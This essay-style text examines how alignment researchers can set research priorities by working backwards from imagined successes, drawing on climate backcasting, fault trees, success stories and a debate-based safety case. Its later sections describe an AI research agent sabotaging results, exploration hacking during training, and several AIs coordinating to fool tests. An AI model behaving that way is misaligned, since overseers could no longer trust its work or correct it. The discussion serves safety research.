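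The IEA's net zero pathway is the clearest case of backcasting identifying neglected research. Planning back from zero emissions by 2050 means accounting for every remaining tonne, which existing products cannot do, so it reveals a need for technologies that a projection of market trends would mostly miss. The IEA also graded technologies by maturity, so readers could see which parts of the pathway were missing. In its 2023 update, the share of emissions cuts from technologies not yet on the market had fallen to about 35 per cent, and the IEA pointed to progress with sodium-ion batteries and hydrogen equipment. Its first report may have encouraged that progress, but battery makers already had strong commercial reasons to innovate.

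The same requirement also allowed modellers to hide a gap. Suppose future generations remove *R* billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The budget becomes:

40 × *T* / 2 = 500 + *R*

If *R* is 500, *T* rises from 25 years to 50, and the deadline moves from 2045 to 2070. Many models that produce climate pathways minimize the cost of reaching the target, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a $100 cost 50 years from now counts as about $9, so large removals late in the century appear cheap.

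Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticised the result in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). Most pathways to 2°C relied heavily on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon, which people had barely begun to do. The models typically assumed plantations covering one to two times the area of India. Anderson and Peters called relying on these removals "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because if they failed, later generations would be stuck with the extra warming.

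Fixing the outcome makes it easier to be too optimistic about a technology. If a forecaster is too optimistic, the forecast looks too good and someone may question it. A backcast meets its target by construction, so its result looks the same however optimistic the backcaster is, and the optimism goes into whichever step has the least evidence against it.

Modellers can reply that a pathway shows what would have to happen and doesn't predict that it will. Some carbon removal also seems unavoidable, because farming and aviation will be hard to clean up completely. On this view, removal is another neglected technology that backcasting has brought to attention, like advanced batteries. This defence holds if governments respond by funding the missing research, but not if the pathway misleads them into treating the removals as already available and cutting emissions more slowly.

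Actual carbon removal remains far below what these pathways assume. In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC reported that pathways to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot relied on plant-based removal for 30 to 780 billion tonnes of CO2 this century and on machines for up to 310 billion more. The IEA's 2021 path needed the two methods to remove about 1.9 billion tonnes in 2050. According to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), all the newer methods together were removing about 1.3 million tonnes a year, less than a thousandth of the IEA's figure.

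One way to test such a step is to forbid it and run the exercise again. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues built a pathway to 1.5°C without plant-based carbon capture or similar technologies. In their pathway, better buildings, transport and appliances cut the world's energy demand in 2050 to about 40 per cent below its level at the time of the study. This brought back the question Lovins had asked in 1976 about what people want energy for. Modellers had largely been able to avoid that question because they could assume that carbon would be removed from the atmosphere.

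Having AI systems do the remaining alignment research is the tempting step in an alignment backcast. It is attractive for the same reasons as carbon removal, because it comes late in the story, gets cheaper as the technology improves, and nobody can yet show that it will fail. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have given reasons to doubt it. A group could follow Grubler's example by writing its success story with and without this step, then looking at which research appears only in the version without it.

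## How imagined outcomes become a ranking of research

Writing a success story with and without a tempting step shows which research depends on that step, but not how much any of the research matters. To rank problems, a group has to estimate how much solving each one would change the chance of success. A group that imagines only success, or only failure, collects only part of the evidence it needs for that estimate.

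### What each list measures

Suppose a group writes many stories in which AI development went well and counts how often researchers in them had solved some problem X. The count estimates P(X | success), the probability that researchers solve X given that things go well. If the group writes stories of disaster and counts how often X was still unsolved, it estimates P(not X | failure). But someone choosing research wants to know the difference that X makes:

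D(X) = P(success | X) − P(success | not X)

Bayes' rule gives the first term:

P(success | X) = P(X | success) × P(success) / [P(X | success) × P(success) + P(X | failure) × P(failure)]

The formula for P(success | not X) is the same, with "not X" in place of X. Success stories supply P(X | success), and failure stories supply P(X | failure), which is 1 minus P(not X | failure). The formula needs both, so more stories of one kind can't replace the other. It also needs P(success), which has to come from a forecast.

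A single list can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose P(success) is 0.4 and a group is choosing among three problems: (A) teaching models to follow ordinary instructions, (B) detecting when a model deceives its testers, and (C) proving mathematically that a powerful system is safe. The numbers below are not estimates for the real problems.

| Problem | Solved in successes | Solved in failures | Unsolved in failures | Chance of success if solved | Chance of success if unsolved | Difference |
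|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 20% | 43% | 25% | 0.18 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 90% | 77% | 27% | 0.50 |
| C | 3% | 2% | 98% | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |

We can check the row for B with 1,000 imagined futures, of which 400 succeed and 600 fail. Researchers solve B in 200 of the successes and 60 of the failures. Of the 260 futures with a solution, 200 (77 per cent) succeed. Of the other 740, 200 (27 per cent) succeed.

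A ranks first on the success list because researchers solve it in nearly every success, but they also solve it in most failures. C ranks first on the failure list because it is unsolved in 98 per cent of failures, but it is also unsolved in 97 per cent of successes. B ranks second on both lists, although it makes by far the largest difference to the outcome.

The difference can also be written in a form that separates what the stories contribute from what the forecast contributes:

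D(X) = [P(X | success) − P(X | failure)] × P(success) × P(failure) / [P(X) × P(not X)]

The sign of the difference depends only on the first bracket, which doesn't contain P(success). Optimists and pessimists who agree about the stories will therefore agree about which problems are associated with success. In this example they also agree about the order, which is B, A, C whether the chance of success is 5 or 80 per cent. At 5 per cent, the differences shrink to 0.18 for B, 0.03 for A and 0.02 for C.

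The figure for C is sensitive to small errors. If researchers solved C in 2 per cent of successes instead of 3, the difference would be zero. If they solved it in 1 per cent of failures instead of 2, the difference would be 0.27. Nobody can tell these cases apart by imagining futures, so the method is least reliable for problems that people rarely expect to be solved. Explanation bias is a further source of error, because writing the stories may shift the group's estimate of P(success).

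### When the difference is not an effect

Even an accurate difference is only a correlation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments slow AI development in 40 per cent of futures. Of these, 80 per cent succeed, and researchers solve B in 62 per cent because they have more time. Developers race in the other 60 per cent of futures. Only about 13 per cent of those succeed, and researchers solve B in 2 per cent of them.

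Now suppose that solving B has no effect on the outcome in either kind of future. The lists still match the table, with B solved in 50 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, and the difference is still 0.50. The slowdown produced both the success and the solution to B, so a researcher who moved to B because of this number would not make success more likely.

The error can also go the other way. Researchers might develop ways to shut down a rogue system only after serious accidents. Those methods could then appear in more failures than successes, even if they prevent some failures.

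Unlike a statistician with a table of results, story writers can take one story, change only whether researchers solved X, and ask whether the ending changes. In the slow futures above, the ending would stay the same. The answer is only as reliable as the group's understanding of causes, but asking the question at least stops people from counting everything that accompanied success as a reason for it.

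### What one more researcher adds

A large effect is not enough reason to work on a problem, because one more person may hardly change the chance of solving it. The value of that person's work is the effect of solving the problem multiplied by how much the person raises the probability of solving it.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives a simple model of that increase. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, built the model for much larger outcomes, such as humanity's survival. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of the outcome. It assumes that a unit of effort moves the log-odds by the same amount, α, whatever their starting value. The gain in probability is then about α × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and tiny when p is near 0 or 1. If α is 0.1, a unit of effort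 adds 2.5 percentage points to a 50 per cent chance but only about 0.1 to a 1 per cent chance.

Applied to research problems, the model gives a convenient result. Multiplying α × P(X) × P(not X) by D(X) cancels the denominator in the second formula for D(X), which leaves:

value of one more researcher = α × P(success) × P(failure) × [P(X | success) − P(X | failure)]

If α is the same for every problem, a group can rank problems by subtracting one list from the other. B scores 40 points, A scores 10 and C scores 1. Subtracting is easier than estimating D(X) and much less sensitive to small errors about C.

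But Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, partly because some already have many more people working on them than others. Suppose that 1,000 people work on A, 100 on B and 10 on C, and that for each problem a 1 per cent increase in effort closes 0.1 per cent of the gap between P(X) and certainty. Adding one person to C increases effort by 10 per cent, which raises the chance of solving C by about 1 percentage point and the chance of success by about 0.1 points. Adding one person to B raises the chance of success by about 0.04 points, and adding one to A by about 0.0003.

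C therefore ranks last under one assumption and first under the other. Its correct rank depends on whether researchers rarely solve C because few people try or because it is extremely hard. Imagining futures can't show which is true, since both explanations produce the same stories. A group has to find out how many people work on C today and what happened to those who tried.

### Path sets and cut sets

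Scoring each problem separately also hides how problems depend on one another. Reliability engineers, who study how systems fail, handle such dependencies with path sets and cut sets. A path set is a set of conditions that together guarantee success, and a cut set is a set of failures that together guarantee failure. Either is minimal if removing any member would break the guarantee.

Take an alignment plan with three parts. Researchers may find method M or method O, and either would be good enough. Developers must also apply whichever method exists, a condition called H:

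success = (M or O) and H

The minimal path sets are {M, H} and {O, H}. The minimal cut sets are {no H} and {no M, no O}.

In one success story, researchers find M, developers apply it and all goes well. The story correctly identifies a path set that a group could build a plan on. But it makes M and H look equally necessary, although O could replace M and nothing could replace H. In one failure story, researchers find M, but the company is in a hurry and doesn't use it. This shows that losing H is fatal whatever else researchers achieve, but it doesn't show whether anyone should work on O.

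An incomplete set of success stories makes solving particular problems look more necessary than it is, while an incomplete set of failure stories makes solutions look more sufficient than they are. If the group knows only the path set {M, H}, it will think success is impossible without M and will overrate research on M. If it knows only the cut set {no M, no O}, it will think finding either method is enough and won't ask whether developers will use it.

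Suppose the chances are 60 per cent for M, 50 per cent for O and 50 per cent for H, all independent. The chance of finding at least one method, M or O, is 80 per cent, so the chance of success is 40 per cent. Adding one percentage point to H raises the chance of success by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for M and 0.2 for O. These values change as work proceeds. If someone finds O, further work on M no longer raises the chance of success, and each point added to H raises it by a full point.

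*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares working from failure with working from success, using a pair of valves that must operate twice. At least one valve has to open each time, and both have to close afterwards. Each valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close. If one valve stays shut, the other can still open, so the main danger is a valve that sticks open. With two valves and two operations, that can happen in four ways, giving a probability of failure of 8 in 10,000. Working from success meant listing three combinations of working parts, calculating the probability of each and adding them up. This gave essentially the same answer but took much more work.

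Another reason they recommend working from failure is that people agree on it more easily. People can argue about whether a new aircraft that flies fast but carries too little is a success, but everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. They also think that, in practice, a system usually has more ways to succeed than to fail. A safety analysis of the Minuteman nuclear missile needed only three fault trees, one for each event the analysts wanted to prevent, whereas an analysis of success can need several hundred models.

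Vesely and colleagues' point about agreement applies fairly well to alignment, since researchers who define alignment differently could still agree that human extinction would be a failure. It applies less well to a gradual loss of human control, because they concede that partial failures are hard to model.

The handbook's claim that there are fewer ways to fail than to succeed may not carry over to alignment. Researchers who expect alignment to be very hard think that most ways of building superintelligence end badly, so their list of successes would be shorter than their list of failures. The handbook also warns that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds most credible. This limitation is modest for valves, whose faults engineers have recorded for decades, but it is serious for systems that don't exist yet.

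### Planning only for futures where success is possible

A group that does this arithmetic may not like its estimate of P(success). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation put a mission's chance of success so low that it discouraged the agency from doing more such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some alignment researchers instead respond to low estimates by assuming that success is still possible and asking what they should do in that case, because otherwise nothing they do matters.

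A sound argument supports this. Forethought compares two campaigns for a city bill, each with even odds. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, they will follow a mayor who has already decided, but the campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying is worth much more in the first case.

The following example applies the same model to AI with invented numbers. Suppose futures are hopeless with 60 per cent probability (a 1 per cent chance of success), open with 20 per cent probability (a 50 per cent chance) and easy with 20 per cent probability (a 95 per cent chance). If effort shifts the log-odds of success equally in all of them, 76 per cent of its expected benefit comes from the open futures. Planning only for those futures ignores the other 24 per cent, and the plan may fail if the group has misjudged which futures are open. It would be better to weight each kind of future by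 its probability and by how much effort can change its chance of success.

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows a phrase from card games for the optimistic approach. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and play as if one of them will come. The post replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued earlier that year that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to "die with dignity", meaning raise the log-odds of survival as far as possible, however low they are. Ladish thinks the two strategies are identical and only the attitude differs. Yudkowsky had also warned against a habit that talk of outs could encourage.

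Some people respond to each piece of bad news by reasoning that if it is true, everyone is doomed, so they may as well assume it is false. Yudkowsky objects that people do this repeatedly without keeping count. He thinks that if an expected-value argument justified betting everything on one improbable assumption, it would justify only one such bet, ever. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character makes this move so often that the world she plans for may be quite unlike the real one.

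Each uncertain assumption that a research programme depends on lowers its expected value. Suppose a programme would add 30 percentage points to the chance of success if governments delay superintelligence, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they will. The programme is worth 6 points on average, which is excellent. If it also needs two more independent assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of holding, all three hold in only 1 in 125 futures, and the programme is worth 0.24 points. A dull project that adds half a point in 80 per cent of futures is worth more, at 0.4 points. People are most likely to leave out of this calculation the assumptions that look like ordinary steps in a plan, as large-scale carbon removal did in climate pathways.

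Yudkowsky's alternative is to work on the future one expects. When asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) how he would reallocate researchers, he first said he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, and thought the best way to prepare for an unknown miracle was probably to do better in the most likely future. This approach guards against wishful thinking but gives little help with ranking research, since it doesn't identify which work would be useful if a miracle came.

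Ladish replies that an assumption can be improbable without being a comfortable one. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. In the three-part plan, someone who works on H, getting developers to apply a method, relies on someone else to find M or O. That reliance doesn't lower the ranking of H, because if nobody finds a method, no other work in the plan would have helped either. Forethought likewise concludes that when factors multiply, people working on one should act optimistically about the others. But this reasoning doesn't justify assuming that M will work and therefore dropping O, because success doesn't require M. It justifies an assumption only if every route to success needs it, not just the group's favourite route.

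Applying the test requires a list of routes to success, and readers of Ladish's post criticized this requirement. Card players can work out every card that would save them, but nobody can list every route to a good outcome with AI, so people end up playing to the outs they happen to have thought of. Ladish partly agrees, and says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

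Imagining only success also changes what a group believes about the rest of the world. Garrabrant (2018), in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, illustrates this with forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. His example is Alice, who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if nothing else interferes. She also thinks that, without such AI, a nuclear war would cause extinction at some equally random time in the same period. Leaving war aside, her median date for AI is 50 years away. Given that no war happens first, her median is much earlier, because a war is more likely to come first if AI would arrive late. The chance that no war has happened by year *t* is 1 − *t*/100, so the median solves (1 − *t*/100)² = 1/2 and is about 29 years. Garrabrant gives 33, which is the mean.

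A reader of his post gave an example. Someone forecasts when a human will first set foot on another planet, allowing for a disaster that could delay it. As the imagined disaster gets worse, the forecast gets later, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The question then excludes it, and the forecast suddenly jumps to an earlier date.

Garrabrant was writing about forecasts, not how to choose research, and did so four years before Yudkowsky's essay. But the same thing happens when a group bases its plans on a success story. In the invented example where solving B has no effect, governments slow development in 40 per cent of all futures but in 80 per cent of the successful ones. A group that imagines success will therefore tend to imagine a slowdown, and a ten-year research programme will look practical even though the group has no new evidence that a slowdown is coming.

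The distortion grows as success becomes less likely. According to *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely I*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people who expect disaster can explain survival only by something strange, such as an AI-enabled coup or attacks on data centres. These futures differ, so work that helps in one may do harm in another. For example, shifting power from AI companies to governments could help if humanity survived because governments acted unusually wisely, but hurt if it survived because they blundered into a war that halted AI development. Planning only for successful futures would therefore produce the least usable plans for pessimists, who have the strongest motive to plan that way.

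Garrabrant's remedy is to imagine that the catastrophe doesn't happen, instead of selecting the futures that happen to avoid it. If Alice imagines a future with a war in year 40, she replaces it with one in which neither event has happened by then, and continues from there. Her median returns to 50 years. A group setting research priorities can similarly start from the future it actually expects, change one thing and follow the consequences. This also helps it tell a cause of success from something that merely accompanies it. The remedy works cleanly for Alice because her two events have no causes in common. But if a group supposes that governments delay superintelligence by ten years, it can't hold everything else fixed, because the delay would change who does the research, who pays for it and which AI systems they have to study.

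## Alignment priorities drawn from imagined success

AI safety researchers have written many accounts of how advanced AI could go badly and few of how it could go well. *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, 2022) quotes the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who saw "a big vacuum" where a realistic best case should be and thought a vision that AI companies endorsed would easily be worth billions of dollars. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario *AI 2040*, makes the same complaint four years later and adds that regulators can't guide AI development without knowing what outcome they want.

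Some people who want more success stories argue that humanity has to avoid every path to failure but needs only one path to success. The two tasks are logically the same, because a complete path to success blocks every path to failure, but they lead people to divide the work differently. When each team has a clear disaster in mind, one can study how models reason, another can protect models from theft and another can draft rules for releasing them without anyone asking whether their work adds up to a good outcome, whereas anyone who tries to describe the good outcome has to ask that question.

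### Five stories and the research each one needs

Wei Dai's *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019) began from the observation that researchers who say they want safe AI often mean different things. Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, collected five scenarios in which a line of research contributes to a good result:

- Sovereign Singleton: a superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
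- Pivotal Tool: an AI performs one limited but decisive act, such as shutting down rival projects, and then waits for instructions.
- Corrigible Contender: AIs that follow their users' short-term wishes compete successfully with other AIs, including unaligned ones.
- Interim Quality-of-Life Improver: governments limit AI while researchers work on safety, and people meanwhile use weaker, safer systems to cure diseases and solve technical problems.
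- Research Assistant: a leading project uses AI to speed up its own research and so extends its lead.

Dai then compared them on seven features, five of which appear below. "Reliance on human safety" means how much the story depends on people using the AI wisely.

| Story | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on human safety | Lead needed over other AIs | Can it afford a weaker AI for safety's sake? | Needs strong global coordination? |
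|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal Tool | Medium | High | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible Contender | High | High | None | No | No |
| Interim Improver | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No |

Dai had been puzzled that people who work towards a Contender worry more about limiting how much capability safety measures sacrifice than people who work towards a Singleton do, although a Singleton needs the bigger lead. He found the reason through the comparison. A project far ahead of its rivals can give up some capability, while a Contender that gave up much would lose to unaligned competitors. Two researchers could therefore agree on exactly how much a safety technique slows a model down and still disagree about whether it is worth developing.

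Dai asks whether Research Assistant is the best story to aim for, as it appears to be. There is good reason to doubt this, because an assistant only helps a project reach one of the other stories, and its "low" difficulty leaves out the difficulty of reaching that story.

The ratings are Dai's own, and a reader disputed several. That reader thought the Pivotal Tool story relied little on human safety, because they had imagined competent and careful people using the tool. Another reader replied that assuming good people doesn't make the story rely on them any less. The exchange was useful because it brought out an assumption about who would hold the tool, which wasn't clear from the name "Pivotal Tool". A third reader thought the field was so young that most technical work would help in most stories. Dai partly agreed, but replied that research on safe oracles, AIs that only answer questions,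 makes most sense to someone who hopes for a Pivotal Tool.

### From good endings to a list of measures

Hobbhahn and four co-authors wrote six short stories in which the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with enormous effects on the economy and society, goes well. In one, alignment turns out to be easy. In another, many technical and legal safeguards work in combination. The other four rely respectively on an accident that prompts strict regulation, a first powerful system that happens to be aligned, cooperation between the United States and China, and a government project far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety. The team then asked which "catalysts" would make each story more likely.

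Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, appear as a catalyst in three of the six stories, more than any other measure. Benchmarks, audits, treaties, domestic laws, security clearances and diplomacy each appear in two. Ranking measures by this count would be a mistake, since companies may also have red teams in futures that end badly.

The stories are more useful where they rely on a convenient assumption. In the story about combined safeguards, a model sometimes fools several tests but never all of them. Asking what would make that true leads to the research problem of designing tests that don't fail together, which isn't on the list of catalysts. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards might not keep up with more intelligent systems, or that several AIs might cooperate to fool them.

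Readers found other gaps. In the accident story, an AI at a finance firm causes a stock market crash, and governments respond by restricting powerful AI in general. One commenter expected governments to regulate only AI in finance and let companies keep training larger models. Another suggested adding a story in which one actor performs a decisive act before anyone builds human-level AI. The team had considered this but left it out because it might damage the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people in AI safety. People can also hold back in a pre-mortem because they fear leaks. Published success stories may therefore omit those that people found embarrassing, along with any research priorities that would have followed from them.

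### Theories of victory

In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis set strict standards for a theory of victory. The end state, which the group calls an "endgame", must make the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible, last, and leave humanity free to choose its future. The strategy must be plausible and set out what people should do, which excludes stories that depend on luck. The whole theory should also hold up under different assumptions, such as how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment is.

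Convergence Analysis wants a lasting endgame to have an expected time to failure of several hundred or thousands of years. If the chance of failure is the same every year, an expected time of 1,000 years means an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, which adds up to about 10 per cent over a century. At 1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 63 per cent. A company could reasonably describe either annual figure as low when it releases a product. Someone who starts by imagining a lasting endgame will therefore care more about methods that stay reliable as systems change than about assessing the next model well.

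The group discusses three theories without choosing between them:

- Under a moratorium, countries agree to keep AI below some level of capability. They would have to control access to computing power and resist strong incentives to cheat.
- An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with AI, that enforces safety on everyone. Mistakes made in building it could become permanent.
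- Defensive acceleration means developing protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones. It is hard to predict which technologies will favour defence, and companies have little incentive to develop them first.

The choice between the Leviathan and a moratorium affects how much alignment research matters, and which kind. The Leviathan needs an extremely powerful system that stays under control. A moratorium depends much less on such a system, but someone would have to work out which level of capability is too dangerous.

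The term "theory of victory" comes from military strategy. A reader objected that strategists build such theories by studying what failed in earlier wars, but there are no past contests over AI to study. Convergence Analysis does offer nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and argued for world government. Neither proposal succeeded, and countries ended up relying on mutual deterrence, which the group does not count as security because it depends on leaders acting rationally.

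People have proposed similar theories before, but we can't tell from this history which of them would have worked. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that thieves can copy a trained model, and AI's peaceful uses give everyone a reason to build it. So the objection seems right that a theory of victory deserves limited confidence. But writing one can still expose conflicts between plans that people are already pursuing.

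In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compare nine visions and ask which policies are worth pursuing under many of them. They consider the dangers of a takeover by misaligned AI, a war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. According to *Visions of Victory*, part of a BlueDot course on AI safety, they sort the visions by how much control governments have over AI and how centralised its development is.

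Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all nine visions. Increasing America's lead over China is less valuable in visions meant to preserve a balance of power. An alignment group could test its own options by checking how many visions each would help. For example, detecting deception would help in nearly all of Dai's stories, whereas reducing the resources that safety requires matters most for a Contender.

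### What happens after alignment works

Unlike a story about misaligned AI, a success story has to continue after someone has prevented the misalignment, so its author soon needs to say what the aligned system is for. One reader asked Hobbhahn's team what would happen if bad actors built the first aligned system, or if well-meaning people built it but didn't know what to do with it.

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay on LessWrong, assumes that people have solved the main technical and political problems and describes an ordinary morning for Alice, who runs a company that has built a superintelligence. Bob, a copy of that system, works as her assistant. Alice can't follow the details of her company's research, but she remains in charge of it. The author wants a coherent picture of a successful future so that people working on the unsolved problems know what their solutions have to fit.

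The essay distinguishes three kinds of alignment target, the thing developers direct an AI towards. A static target is a fixed specification, such as a particular theory of ethics. A semi-static target is a fixed procedure the AI uses to work out for itself what to pursue. With a fully dynamic target, people permanently keep the power to change the AI's goals. The author prefers a fully dynamic target because human values are vague and keep changing, and because people could still adopt a perfect fixed target if they later found one.

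This choice raises several research problems. Developers would need an AI that accepts a change of goals even when it is confident that people want the old ones. The AI would have to value human feedback without manipulating people to make their feedback easier to predict. Bob also has to explain research that is beyond Alice's understanding, and do it well enough for her to make real decisions about it. Researchers who imagined only a takeover might never reach that last problem, because it arises when the AI is honest and comes from the limits of human understanding.

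In the essay, a human-led international institution sets core rules, some of which no user can override. Countries agree on the few values they can all accept, starting with respect for one another's security. Feedback from people higher in the chain of command counts for more. Under this arrangement, how the people at the top are chosen matters as much as any training technique.

The scenario's weakest point is how AIs are checked for deception. The author accepts that a human official couldn't catch a superintelligence that meant to deceive him, and relies on other AIs to do so. Some of those come from a different company, which helps, but nearly all powerful AIs in this world learn the same core norms, so they could share the same flaws.

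An interim arrangement must eventually be replaced by a lasting one, and few of the stories explain how. Dai admitted being confused about what follows the Pivotal Tool's decisive act. Fully solving alignment might take years or decades more, and during that time many governments would want to seize a powerful AI that obeys whoever holds it. When asked how stable success would be, a member of Hobbhahn's team expected something like today's nuclear order "on steroids", in which a small disturbance could still cause a total collapse.

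A safeguard that alignment researchers design for the interim might obstruct what comes next. For example, an AI trained to obey one company would need some way to come under the control of a wider institution, and whatever allows that transfer could also help someone steal control of the AI.

### Safety cases as backcasts

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe in a particular use. Companies in safety-critical industries write them for systems they are building. Alignment researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for systems that don't exist yet. This is a technical form of backcasting, because the researchers assume that a future AI is safe to use and then break that conclusion into the claims that would have to be true. The claims they have no evidence for become research problems.

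*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is somewhat better at it than people. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does a week or two of human work, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results that lead the company to trust a bad safety method.

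The company trains the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a judge picks the winner, which receives the reward. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend against a strong opponent than a true one, so that people can supervise answers they couldn't check unaided. The sketch depends on four claims.

| Claim | Planned support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
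| The agent has learned to debate about as well as it can | A proof that strong, efficient debaters exist, and signs that more training brings little gain | Evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies it could have learned |
| An agent that debates well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof that a short debate approximates an exhaustive one, and trials of human judges | Evidence that small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the result, and that judges have few systematic biases |
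| It stays honest in use | Continued training during use | A method for settings where even a few errors would be disastrous |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | The isolated data centre, the resets and repeated checks on each paper | Good estimates of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The most serious gap is in the first row. A model might deliberately avoid a good strategy during training so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, an agent that knew an honest counterargument might never use it. The sketch needs a guarantee that this isn't happening, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get one. In their diagram, they also leave the evidence box blank for the assumption about small errors in probability and for their belief, which they call "mostly a hunch", that exploration hacking is the main thing that could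 go wrong.

The last claim relies on a low-stakes setting, where the company can correct mistakes before they add up to serious damage. If the worst single decision does ρ of damage and the company retrains the model every k decisions, it can lose at most ρ × k before a correction. If ρ is a ten-thousandth of everything at stake and k is 100, the maximum loss is 1 per cent.

Sabotage also takes several bad actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, of which one on average is bad. If bad actions are independent and sabotage requires ten, about one run in nine million contains enough. If sabotage requires three, 8 per cent of runs contain enough. But an agent planning sabotage would not time its bad actions at random. It could take ten in one run and none in the next nine, and still average one per run. Buhl and colleagues therefore need the error limit to hold within each run.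 They also list as unsolved the danger that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same underlying system produces them all.

From these gaps they derive five areas for research:

- better debate methods, including ones that stop a debater winning with a flawed argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find;
- experiments on whether debate works in practice, since so far it has improved judges' accuracy mainly when the debaters had information the judges lacked;
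- ways to detect and prevent exploration hacking;
- methods for high-stakes settings, where the company can't afford to wait for retraining to correct an error;
- a better understanding of how far honest answers lead to aligned actions.

The sketch also became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. None of the narrative success stories has led as clearly to a research programme.

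Optimism is harder to hide in an argument written out in this form than in a climate pathway, where a doubtful technology looks the same as a proven one. Buhl and colleagues also have to state, as a separate claim, that their list of dangers is complete. People shown a shortened fault tree hardly noticed the missing branches, and having to consider such a claim might have made them look. But the claim doesn't identify what is missing. The planned evidence for it is expert opinion and attempts to find further problems, and experts missed branches too.

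*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for borrowing a term from safety engineering without the practice. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers mostly use it to justify a system that developers have already built. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which was written before the system existed and includes continued training during use. But the sketch assumes that a company has decided to build and use the agent. An engineer following the older practice would also ask whether a different design would remove the danger.

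Another weakness is that the sketch follows a single route. The argument from debate needs exploration guarantees, but a researcher who found a different way to supervise strong AI might not. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each has flaws. A year later, Bowkis and Buhl warned that it is easy to overestimate how independent such arguments are.

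### Vague endings, assumed cooperation and single paths

Many success stories are too short to show what they depend on. One reader asked Dai whether a success story covered only how AI develops or also who uses it and how. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that their scenarios often leave out important counterarguments. Without such details, a group can't tell whether a piece of research is missing or the author just didn't mention it.

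*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, works out its good future step by step. The detail made it easier to criticise. One reader noticed that by 2028 the scenario's political leaders share the AI safety community's view of the problem, including its connection with competition against China. The same reader argued that an American government worried about powerful AI companies would have strong political reasons to take them over, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Nobody could have raised that objection to a story that said only "governments slowed development". But the team spent most of a year working out how a deal could happen, which may have made a deal seem more likely to them than it is, an effect called explanation bias.

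The most common weakness of these success stories is that they assume cooperation. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the *AI 2040* plan as, at its core, an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. *What Success Might Look Like* assumes coordination good enough that no country is planning a war. Hobbhahn's fifth story requires every relevant power to be highly willing to cooperate and able to restrain others that aren't.

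A group imagining success can legitimately suppose a deal to slow AI development, but this makes slow research programmes look practical. The group could guard against that by marking which items on its list would still be worth doing without a deal.

Planning around a single path to success creates a similar problem, because the best path depends on facts nobody knows yet. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three paths and concludes that cooperative development does best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, though it carries the most inherent risk. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least achievable.

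All three recommendations depend partly on how hard alignment is. Research that measured this early would therefore be valuable whichever strategy is best, because it would help governments choose. People writing success stories can easily overlook this research because they have usually decided how hard alignment is before they start.

### What became of the 2024 plan

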